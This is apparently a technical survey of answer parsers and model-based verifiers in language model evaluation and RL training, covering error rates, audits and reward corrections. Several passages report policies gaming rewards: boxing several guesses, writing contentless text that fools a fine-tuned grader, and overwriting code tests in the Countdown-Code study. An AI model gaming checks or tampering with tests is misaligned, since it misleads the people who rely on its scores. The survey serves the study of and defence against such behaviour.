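There is little published evidence that models learn to exploit the parser. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper on xVerify, a model-based verifier, as reporting that policies learned to append `\boxed{}` to get past Math-Verify. They present this as a way of avoiding missed matches, like answering in Chinese when the verifier rejects English. If the boxed answer is correct, the response deserves its reward, and the main risk is that researchers mistake better formatting for an improvement in mathematical ability.

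If a parser accepts a response when any of its boxes matches the reference answer, a model could exploit it by boxing several guesses. Suppose the model's first guess is right 40% of the time, its second 20% and its third 10%. Boxing all three would raise recorded accuracy from 40% to 70% without any gain in ability. A parser that takes only the last box, as NVIDIA's does by default, removes this incentive.

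Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies describes no training run in which a policy learned to exploit the parser. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because researchers would have to inspect the responses to notice, and many may not have done so. Ray's deliberately written wrong responses don't show that a policy would find such exploits either.

Exploits should also be less common when a parser extracts one answer and compares it with a reference. The policy isn't shown the reference answer, and text that happens to match on one question will usually fail on the next, whereas "Certainly" worked on every question. A real parser is easier to exploit if it has an error that works across many questions, such as a wide numeric tolerance or a rule that accepts any of several answers.

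### Do learned exploits persist?

An exploit can carry over to tasks outside training. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access rules whose features it had never seen, and it still cited nearly every feature. It found 96.5% of the relevant features, but only 70.2% of those it cited were relevant. The real rules were lenient towards long lists, so the model still had the highest combined score of any version they tested and would have been chosen on that score alone.

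Models can also learn exploits through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's responses. Gupta and Joshi describe *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study in which the model could overwrite the tests that checked its code. Only 1.2% of the distillation examples contained such cheating. Two of the six models trained on this data, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

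Two of eight models trained without distillation also learned to cheat, so the study doesn't clearly show that distillation makes cheating more common. But the damage was smaller in those two, because their true reward only levelled off. Removing examples that failed a check of true reward prevented the inherited cheating.

The most serious concern is that a model which learns to cheat in training may also misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Both that study and *Countdown-Code* concern code tests, not regex parsers. Tampering with a test is also much more clearly cheating than opening a response with "Certainly", so neither study establishes that exploiting an answer parser would lead to wider misbehaviour.

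## Is a language model a better grader than a pattern?

Language models can do some or all of a parser's work. In one design, a model extracts the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the reference. In another, a model judges whether the response agrees with the reference answer. A third asks the model that wrote the response to restate its answer briefly. All three generally grade saved responses better than regex patterns do. Their advantage is less certain when the grades are used as training rewards, because the policy may learn to write text that the grading model wrongly accepts.

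### Extracting the answer with a model

Yu and colleagues trained xFinder only to extract answers. It takes the question, the response and the range of possible answers, then returns the response's final answer or indicates that there is none. For a response that ends "I'd go with the second one", xFinder returns B, and a program compares B with the reference answer.

Yu and colleagues tested xFinder on 4,482 responses to questions from datasets it hadn't seen in training. People had marked the intended answer in each.

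| Method | Correct extractions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| OpenCompass patterns (letters and mathematics only) | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| lm-evaluation-harness patterns | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |

The patterns' verdicts are more accurate than their extractions because a failed extraction still gives the correct verdict when the response is wrong. The verdicts would therefore be less accurate on a model that answers most questions correctly.

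The prompts in this test didn't prescribe an answer format, which put the patterns at a disadvantage. But the smaller xFinder model also did better on another set of responses, from models told to end with "The answer is". It extracted 96.9% of those answers correctly, compared with 81.1% for the harness's patterns.

xFinder suits tasks with a known set of possible answers. It doesn't help a program recognise that two formulas are equal.

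### Judging the whole response

A judging model receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns a verdict without a separate extraction step. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 14 models for this task. The training data included rewritten answers, such as Roman numerals in place of option letters and equivalent forms of mathematical expressions. The paper compared these models with other graders on new datasets, using human labels.

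| Grader | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, mathematics | F1, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% | 91.9% | 80.0% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 96.7% | 95.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| Math-Verify | 55.5% | 87.7% | 64.2% |

Math-Verify's overall accuracy is low partly because the test included sentiment labels and other answers it wasn't designed to grade. The mathematics columns are a fairer comparison, but accuracy can mislead there too, because only about a fifth of the mathematics responses seem to have been correct. A grader that rejected everything would have been right nearly 80% of the time. F1, which combines precision and recall, doesn't count correct rejections.

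If Math-Verify made few false positives, its two mathematics figures imply that it accepted only about half of the correct responses. Its recall was far higher in Huang and colleagues' tests. The difference probably arose because many of Chen and colleagues' prompts set no answer format and their test data, like their training data, contained rewritten answers. xVerify's lead is probably smaller on responses that follow a clear format.

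In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with a third verdict, "invalid", for faulty questions and for responses that are cut off, repetitive or refusals. They built a harder test by collecting more than 1.3 million responses, discarding those on which several models agreed, and having people label disputed cases. CompassVerifier's accuracy ranged from 85.0% with 3 billion parameters to 90.8% with 32 billion. GPT-4.1 scored 81.1%, and three xVerify models scored between 79.0% and 80.8%. These scores are lower than in Chen and colleagues' test because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases.

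In some hard cases, whether an answer is correct depends on the question. If the question asks for an expression in its simplest form, an equivalent unsimplified expression is wrong, but a symbolic comparison would accept it. A judge that reads the question can reject it, although Liu and colleagues found that general models often accepted such answers too.

General models can also disagree widely as judges. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* gave five models the same instructions for grading Qwen3-32B's responses to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Three judges put its accuracy between 47.6% and 49.5%, but Qwen3-32B itself put it at 3.1% and a Llama-based model put it at 93.9%. People who checked samples found that Qwen3-32B rejected correct answers and that the Llama-based model tended to accept everything.

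In the same test, an xVerify model gave four of the five answering models a score of exactly 0%, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than poor judgement. Model judges can also have parsing problems, because a program still has to read their verdicts. For example, the verifiers that Huang and colleagues prompted had to put a 1 or a 0 in a box.

### Asking the model to repeat its answer

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* describes Answer Regeneration, in which the model restates its own answer without further reasoning, so there is no separate judge. On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the option letters instead of using a pattern. For five reasoning models on MMLU, this gave scores 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best extraction rule for each model.

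Some of that gain may come from responses that never gave an answer. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses ended mid-reasoning, many of them stuck in repetition, and regeneration produces an answer for these too. That is useful for estimating what the model knows, but an evaluator measuring whether the model finishes the task shouldn't give credit for those answers.

A different model can also restate the answer, but it may correct it in the process. When Qwen3-8B restated the answers of a weaker Llama-based model, that model's score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. The paper recommends using the same model to answer and to restate.

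### How cheap can a judge be?

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained BERT-as-a-Judge, a small encoder (a model that classifies text instead of writing it), to grade answers. It has 210 million parameters and takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop's processor, so it would take about 40 minutes to grade answers to the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. It performed about as well as general models up to 70 times its size.

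| Task | Regex | Regex, then encoder if parsing fails | Encoder for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

These figures measure agreement with the larger model that labelled the encoder's training data. The encoder may have learned some of that model's mistakes, but the larger model nearly always agreed with people, so the effect is probably small.

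Using the encoder only after a parse failure saves most of the computation but recovers few of the lost answers, because most of the errors occur when the parser finds something and the comparison then fails. A second grader is more useful if it checks every response that the rules reject.

xFinder is cheap as well. Yu and colleagues estimate that its smallest model cost $0.02 to run on 800 responses, compared with about $5 for GPT-4.

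### The case for rules as rewards

Gupta and Joshi recount that DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train its reasoning model R1 because they are hard to game. A rule-based checker accepts a response only if it finds an answer that matches the reference, so meaningless text almost never passes. A language model lacks this safeguard and may accept text that merely resembles a correct answer or claims to be one.

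Measured error rates mostly support this argument. In a comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rule-based checker with an FNR of 10.4% accepted no wrong responses, which gives a *J* of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.50. But one reward model erred towards rejecting, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

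Some judges accept responses with no content. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges accepted such responses at average rates ranging from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. These are older models, but a policy can learn to exploit this kind of error. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening with no answer after it.

Rules are hard to game only when they check the answer itself. The checker that accepted lists of trains was a fixed program too, and models exploited it. Rules also miss correct answers, and adding a language model as a grader can recover some of them.

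### Rules first, then a model

Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify first, sent only the responses it rejected to a language model, and rewarded a response if either grader accepted it. Suppose the rules miss 10% of correct responses and accept no wrong ones, while the model misses 40% of the correct responses it receives and accepts 3% of the wrong ones. The combined FNR is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, and the FPR is 3%, so *J* rises from 0.90 with the rules alone to 0.93.

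However, the rules can't correct the model's false positives, because any response they reject just goes on to the model. The policy can therefore still learn to exploit those false positives.

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 when rules alone graded the answers. Adding a general 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as a second grader raised the score to 57.3 but made training take 25.7% longer. More training with rules alone didn't close the gap.

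Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the second grader by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On saved responses that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it worked worse as a reward. To monitor training, they had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the recorded reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's grades did not, and those grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write responses with no content that the fine-tuned grader accepted.

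The same verifier also failed on two other sets of training questions. The table compares it with General-Verifier, which another research group had fine-tuned. Each ran after the rule-based grader. The first two rows give averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row gives scores on GPQA-Diamond.

| Training questions | Before training | Rules alone | With General-Verifier | With Huang and colleagues' verifier |
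|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the first row doesn't show the collapse. On general science, the policy trained with the exploited verifier ended up slightly worse than the untrained model. Rules alone also did poorly there, because Math-Verify recognised fewer than half of the correct science answers. General-Verifier helped most on general science, so fine-tuning a verifier doesn't always make it exploitable in practice.

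### Why didn't accuracy predict the failure?

The saved responses were models' attempts to solve the problems, so few of them would have been contentless. A verifier could accept every contentless response and still do well on such a test. Training against that verifier can then make such responses common.

Huang and colleagues tested for these errors directly by giving verifiers 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. Their own verifier was easier to fool after fine-tuning, and its acceptance rate for one kind of misleading text rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. In the main results, the two xVerify models they tested accepted no more than about 1% of any kind of deceptive answer.

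xVerify returns its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues call this type of verifier discriminative, in contrast to generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning first. They suggest two reasons why it is harder to fool. Misleading text can steer a generative verifier's reasoning towards the wrong verdict, but a discriminative one writes no reasoning to steer. Its training also focuses entirely on separating correct answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

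A training run supported the first result. With xVerify as the second grader, the recorded reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME exam rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% with the general DeepSeek model as the second grader.

A policy can still exploit a judge that gives a direct verdict, though. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a judge also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to write empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on known deceptive text prevented these collapses, but a new search found other text that fooled it. xVerify's resistance may therefore come more from its training data than from the form of its verdict.

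Tests with deceptive answers don't fully predict what happens in training. For several kinds of deceptive answer, the general DeepSeek model accepted more than a fifth of the examples, yet the policy never exploited these errors during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them, in which case a stronger one might.

### How much does a better verifier add?

Even a verifier that resists exploitation may improve training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but added only 0.8 points when it replaced Math-Verify as the reward. One likely reason is that the policy learns to avoid many of Math-Verify's missed matches by changing how it writes.

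Other experiments found larger gains. Huang and colleagues' general model added 2.3 points, about as much as the second verifier in *TinyV*. Liu and colleagues found that training with CompassVerifier produced a better policy than training with Math-Verify. These studies used different policies and questions, so we can't rank the verifiers by their gains. The science results suggest that a model helps most where answers vary too much for rules to handle.

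Training a policy with an inaccurate judge can be worse than not training it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges with accuracy of at least 92% improved it. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping rules where they have both high precision and high recall, and adding a model, preferably a discriminative one, where they don't.

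The choice is easier for evaluation than for training, because a finished model doesn't learn from the grader's mistakes. The grader's accuracy on saved responses is therefore a much better guide to how well it will work, provided those responses resemble the ones it will grade.

### Forcing the model to use a format

Evaluators can also make answers easier to parse by controlling how the model writes them. With constrained decoding, a program blocks any token that would break a required format, such as a JSON schema, which lists the fields an object must contain and the type of each. This removes most parse failures, although a response can still reach its length limit before the object is complete. It doesn't prevent comparison errors, such as marking 45° wrong when the reference answer is π/4.

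Asking a model for a format is less reliable than enforcing it. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* prompted models to put their choice in an answer field. Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% on MMLU-Pro with a parser that looked for that field and 77.0% with Answer Regeneration.

Researchers disagreed in 2024 about whether format restrictions harm reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered scores on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. On classification tasks, restrictions often helped. Part of the problem was that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in JSON mode, put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help it find the answer.

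Will Kurt of .txt, which makes software for constrained output, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the structured and free-text conditions used different prompts, and that some structured prompts didn't give the model enough information to do the task. When Kurt reran three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better-matched prompts, structured output did slightly better than free text.

The dispute also covered the parser. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to extract the final answers, so that formatting errors wouldn't count as reasoning errors. This was a sensible way to isolate reasoning, but Kurt argued that it turned much of the paper into a test of using one model to parse another's output. An application using a regex would have lost some of the free-text answers, so the comparison left out a practical advantage of structured output.

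Later work suggests that the effect depends on what the format allows. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4% on tasks that included GSM8K. *CRANE* (2025) showed that a grammar permitting only the final answer can limit a model's ability to reason. Its method let the model reason freely and constrained only the parts that had to follow the grammar, which raised accuracy by up to 10 points over other decoding methods. An evaluator can do something similar by putting a free-text reasoning field before the answer field, or by asking for the constrained answer in a second request.

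## How can parser errors be found, reported and corrected?

An evaluator can estimate a parser's error rates by reading a few hundred responses, if someone saved the raw text. Each saved record should hold the complete response, the answer the parser extracted, the rule that matched it and the verdict. Without the raw text, the evaluator must rerun the model, which costs more and may produce different responses.

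The easiest check is to count parse failures separately for each model and task, because an average can hide a parser that fails on one model. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* reports such a count for a benchmark in which models take measurements from medical images. On questions about angles and distances, a regex that accepts only answers inside `<answer>` tags rejected 26.2% of all responses, but 90.8% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

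A parser that rejects few responses may still extract the wrong number from every response it accepts. To find those errors, people have to read accepted responses as well as rejected ones.

### A worked audit

Suppose a model answers 5,000 questions and the parser accepts 3,000 of its responses, for a recorded accuracy of 60%. An auditor draws 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses at random, and people label each one without knowing whether the parser accepted it. The labellers need to agree beforehand on what counts as correct, including whether 1.3% matches 1.27% and whether a missing box is a failure.

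| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Labelled sample | 100 | 100 |
| Correct in the sample | 98 | 15 |
| Wrong in the sample | 2 | 85 |
| Estimated correct in total | 2,940 | 300 |
| Estimated wrong in total | 60 | 1,700 |

It would be a mistake to report an FNR of 15%, because that figure is the share of rejected responses that were correct. To get the FNR, the auditor has to scale each sample up to the size of the group it came from. Each labelled acceptance stands for 30 responses and each labelled rejection for 20, which gives

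FNR = 300 / (2,940 + 300) = 9.3%,

FPR = 60 / (60 + 1,700) = 3.4%.

Pooling the 200 labels without this step would give an FNR of 15/113, or 13.3%, and an FPR of 2/87, or 2.3%. The distortion grows as the two groups become more unequal in size. If the parser had accepted 4,500 of the 5,000 responses and the labels had been the same, the FNR would be 1.7%, but the pooled figure would still be 13.3%.

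Estimates from 100 labels are imprecise. If 15 of 100 sampled responses are correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 23%, so the parser may have missed between 190 and 470 correct answers, and the false negative rate could be between 6% and 14%. The false positive rate is even less certain in relative terms, with a range of about 1% to 11%. Halving the width of these intervals takes roughly four times as many labels.

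The error rate is also uncertain when an audit finds no errors. Zhu and Kang found none in 100 decisions by the model that filtered their training data, and calculated that its true error rate could be as high as 3%. By the same calculation, if the auditor had found no wrong answers among the 100 accepted responses, up to 90 of the 3,000 could still be wrong, for an FPR of about 5%.

The audit also gives a corrected accuracy of 64.8% (3,240/5,000), with a margin of error of about 3.2 points from sampling which responses to label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends an interval that also accounts for the sampling of test questions, which here widens the margin to about 3.4 points. The recorded accuracy of 60% is therefore almost certainly too low, but the audit can't show whether this model is more accurate than one with a true accuracy of 67%.

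Comparing two models requires labeled outputs from both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting *J* for each model, the difference between the two values, and a confidence interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, correcting both models with the same error rates is unsafe. The paper also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

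The auditor can also read the 15 missed matches to find out what to repair. If nine of them end in a full stop that the parser can't handle, one line of code might recover about 180 answers. The auditor should then label a new sample, because a parser adjusted to fit the old sample will look more accurate on it than it really is. Zhu and Kang did this with their filter. They read 100 decisions, added the errors they found to the model's instructions and drew a new sample. The count of zero errors comes from the last of these samples.

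### Regrading with a second parser

Reading a random sample of responses is a good way to estimate error rates, but it is a slow way to find rare errors. Running a second parser over every saved response and reading the cases where the two parsers disagree finds more errors per hour of reading.

MedVision uses a language model, Gemma 4 31B, as its second reader for nearly 500,000 responses from 18 models. The reader searches each full response for an answer but isn't given the image or the reference answer, so it can't favour correct answers. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then finds that sentence in the original response and extracts the digits from it, which prevents the reader from introducing a number the tested model never wrote.

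| Task | Usable answers, regex | Usable answers, with second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 93.4% | 98.4% |

MedVision reports that Llama-3.2-11B's success rate on the tumour task rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. These figures match the share of responses from which the program obtained an answer, so they don't show how many of the recovered measurements were accurate.

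The published results stay unchanged, and a second report appears beside them. It separates answers in another format from responses that give no answer, and labels about 0.4% of responses "undetermined" because the second reader failed on them. MedVision recommends publishing the reader's saved output, since rerunning the same model on the same hardware can give different results.

In MedVision, the second reader cannot overrule an answer the regex found, even if that answer is a number from the middle of the working. The second reader also reads those responses, and MedVision reports how often it agrees with the regex, so an auditor could start with the disagreements. Agreement is less informative, because two parsers can share a fault. If neither can read intervals, both will reject every one, and only a random sample of responses will reveal the error.

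### Testing a verifier before training

Checking saved responses can find only errors that a model has already triggered. Before using a verifier as a reward, researchers also want to know which errors a policy might later learn to trigger. In June 2026, Ray proposed looking for these errors by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs to find ones it mishandles.

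Ray's program starts from simple tasks with known answers and changes correct responses in set ways. It might add a contradictory answer, remove the final-answer marker or replace the result with a nearby number. Because the program makes each change itself, people don't have to label which responses are wrong. A loose verifier and a strict one then grade every response, and a programmer can investigate any that the loose one accepts and the strict one rejects.

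Ray repeated the test with ten random selections of cases. In mathematics, requiring a final-answer marker cut the loose verifier's false positive rate from 83% to 23%, and then parsing numbers more strictly cut it to zero. A loose code verifier accepted 55% of wrong programs, partly because it gave credit for printing the expected text. Checking returned values instead cut this to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

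The zeros apply only to the cases Ray generated. The same person chose the bugs, the wrong responses and the repairs, so the strict verifiers may have other errors that no generated case would reveal.

A second experiment tested whether a simple search would find the loose verifier's errors. The search program repeatedly picked response templates, kept the ones that earned high rewards and altered them. It reached an average reward of 0.967 against the loose mathematics verifier, but the strict verifier accepted only 0.154 of the final responses. The same search reached 0.762 on both measures against the strict verifier. Searching against the loose verifier therefore produced a higher reward but only about a fifth as many correct answers. A basic reinforcement learning method that chose among fixed templates gave almost the same result, with a reward of 0.972 and strict correctness of 0.169.

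These experiments did not use a language model. The bugs were deliberate, the tasks were toy problems, and the templates already contained exploits, so the search only had to select them. Ray reports that 94 of 100 searches found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two tries. But half of the responses in the fuzzing test were exploits, and if the templates had a similar mix, picking two at random would succeed about 75% of the time.

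In Ray's tests, an existing tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Fuzzing with wrong responses also reveals little about missed matches, but Xin's method of rewriting correct answers can find them with as little effort.

### Correcting the reward during training

Researchers who can't repair a verifier but know its error rates can try to compensate for the errors in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections for errors such as rejecting 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

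The backward correction needs both error rates. It rescales the reward so that its average equals the true reward:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

With an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%, an accepted response gets 1.114 and a rejected one −0.023. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.114 − 0.1 × 0.023, which is 1, and a wrong response averages 0. This correction, like the one for recorded accuracy, becomes erratic when *J* is small. With an FNR of 60% and an FPR of 30%, an accepted response gets 7 and a rejected one −3, so a few unlucky verdicts can dominate an update.

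The forward correction needs only the FNR. It reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, without restoring their full size. Accepted responses get a weight equal to the FNR, and rejected ones get FNR − 1. With an FNR of 10%, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. They average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct responses and −*J* for wrong ones. False positives weaken the push against wrong responses but don't reverse it as long as *J* is positive.

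Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO's comparison within each group would cancel a simple rescaling, so training programs have to apply either correction after that step.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that the rules rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. This works when nearly all the responses the parser accepts are correct, but the small model's mistakes also affect the estimate.

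In a test where missed matches depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gupta and Joshi report a smaller gain with real verifiers, of 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections helped, and that the model learned faster with the forward one and its training stayed stable under heavier noise.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated both error rates from labelled examples and used them to correct the rewards given by reward models, which are trained to score responses. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. In an earlier test with artificial noise, one small Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. Corrected rewards can't contain more information than perfect ones, so something else must have contributed,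 such as a regularising effect (the paper's explanation) or chance variation between runs.

### Where the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that all correct responses are equally likely to be rejected and that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted. Wrong reference answers break this assumption because the verifier rejects every correct response to the questions that have them and none to other questions.

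Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers taken from the model's own errors. They gave it the true noise rates, which a real project would have to estimate, but it did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO. Models trained with the forward correction or any of four other modified methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than those trained on clean data. On database queries with real human errors, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on corrected data, and one model did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

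An average error rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, the verifier rewards a particular mistake, and reweighting every question in the same way still gives that mistake a higher reward than the right answer.

Many parser errors are concentrated in one type of answer. Suppose a parser misses 10% of correct answers overall because it can't parse intervals. It rejects every answer to interval questions, so every response to them gets the weight −0.9, and the policy gets no signal that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The parser makes no errors on other questions, so they need no correction. Adding support for intervals to the parser would solve the problem, but a correction based on the average error rate would not.

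Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. In that case, an FPR measured at the start would soon be out of date.

### Learning only from rejections

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) proposes ignoring verdicts that are likely to be wrong instead of correcting them. It covers checks whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. For example, a program that fails a unit test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Depending on the benchmark, 20.7% to 73.0% of Qwen3-4B's accepted responses were wrong.

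Their method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty on a response fades once the policy is less likely to write it than the original model was. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepted 4 of 16 responses, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength, and if it accepted none, the group has no effect. Without this rule, training on very hard questions would make the policy's failed responses less likely even when it had no better responses to shift towards.

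Xu, He and colleagues tested NOPO on code, logic and mathematics, and measured how often the policy solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. NOPO raised Qwen3-4B's average from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. NOPO scored highest in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. There, the model checked its own work and caught only 8.8% of its wrong answers, so NOPO had few rejections to learn from.

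The advantage depends on allowing several attempts, as Qwen3-4B's results on the CodeContests programming problems show:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.04% | 37.23% | 26.87% |
| 16 | 41.18% | 43.75% | 50.47% |
| 512 | 51.05% | 48.54% | 66.95% |

Someone who needs a correct program on the first attempt would still do better with GRPO. NOPO suits applications that can generate many candidates and identify a good one.

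NOPO is also poorly suited to ordinary answer parsers. The responses they accept are usually correct, but many of the responses they reject are correct too, as in *TinyV*'s data, and NOPO would train the policy to avoid those. Training with such a parser should instead rely on acceptances and treat rejections as uncertain.

### What should a training paper report?

Gupta and Joshi found that papers seldom describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. From their review of 58 studies, published in October 2026, they drew up a reporting protocol. Its main items are:

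| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and share of responses it can judge; separately, the grader used for evaluation |
| Verifier errors | FPR and FNR, or *J* with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; share of invalid responses |
| Training | Reward from a trusted grader beside the recorded reward; final and best checkpoints; results with one and several attempts; variation between runs |
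| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; tests newer than the model |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers; published verdicts and code |

The parser's version and settings matter because two configurations of Math-Verify can disagree on a large share of equivalent answers. Xin would add the runtime, since the component that reads LaTeX behaves differently between versions.

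Measuring errors at both the start and end of training matters because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. They treat a similar decline in verifiers with reference answers as a hypothesis, because few studies have measured it during training.

Most projects could manage two audits of 200 labels each. These audits couldn't detect a small change, but they would reveal an exploit that had spread to most of the policy's wrong responses. The protocol also covers the type of error because Egashira and colleagues found that *J* alone doesn't predict whether training will slow down or collapse.

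A trusted grader run alongside the training reward can detect such an exploit during training, as GPT-4o did for Huang and colleagues. The grader doesn't have to supply any rewards, and using perfect grading in only some training steps often left the exploit in place anyway. But the grader has to be hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of open-ended writing in which the policy learned to produce text that also fooled the judge the researchers used as their standard.

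Gupta and Joshi report that in code training, sampling 16 responses per task predicted which weak tests would reward wrong programs, and that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. Parser errors also tend to cluster by type of answer, so a few parser repairs might achieve a similar reduction.

### What do evaluation tools record?

Common evaluation programs already save much of what an audit needs. lm-evaluation-harness stores raw responses separately from extracted answers and can apply several extraction rules to the same responses in one run. Its main evaluation function logs individual samples by default, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points*. Inspect logs every evaluation by default, and UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a viewer for reading the samples one at a time.

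These logs use different formats, and researchers often publish only the final score. Evaluators have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different evaluation programs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public database to make such differences visible. The format has an optional file for individual responses, in which each record must include where the answer was found, how the program extracted it, what it extracted and whether that was the final answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a similar format, with separate records for the question, response, model and score.

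By May 2026, the Every Eval Ever database held more than 200,000 results, but the service or software that ran the model was missing or unknown for about 99% of runs. More than 70% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. A score copied from a paper comes without the model's responses, which an auditor would need to regrade.

Converting logs can also introduce errors. When a sample from lm-evaluation-harness has no numerical score, Batzner and colleagues' converter records a score of zero and marks the response incorrect. The format has fields for a score's statistical uncertainty but no main field for the grader's FPR or FNR, so an evaluator who has measured them must put them in the additional details.
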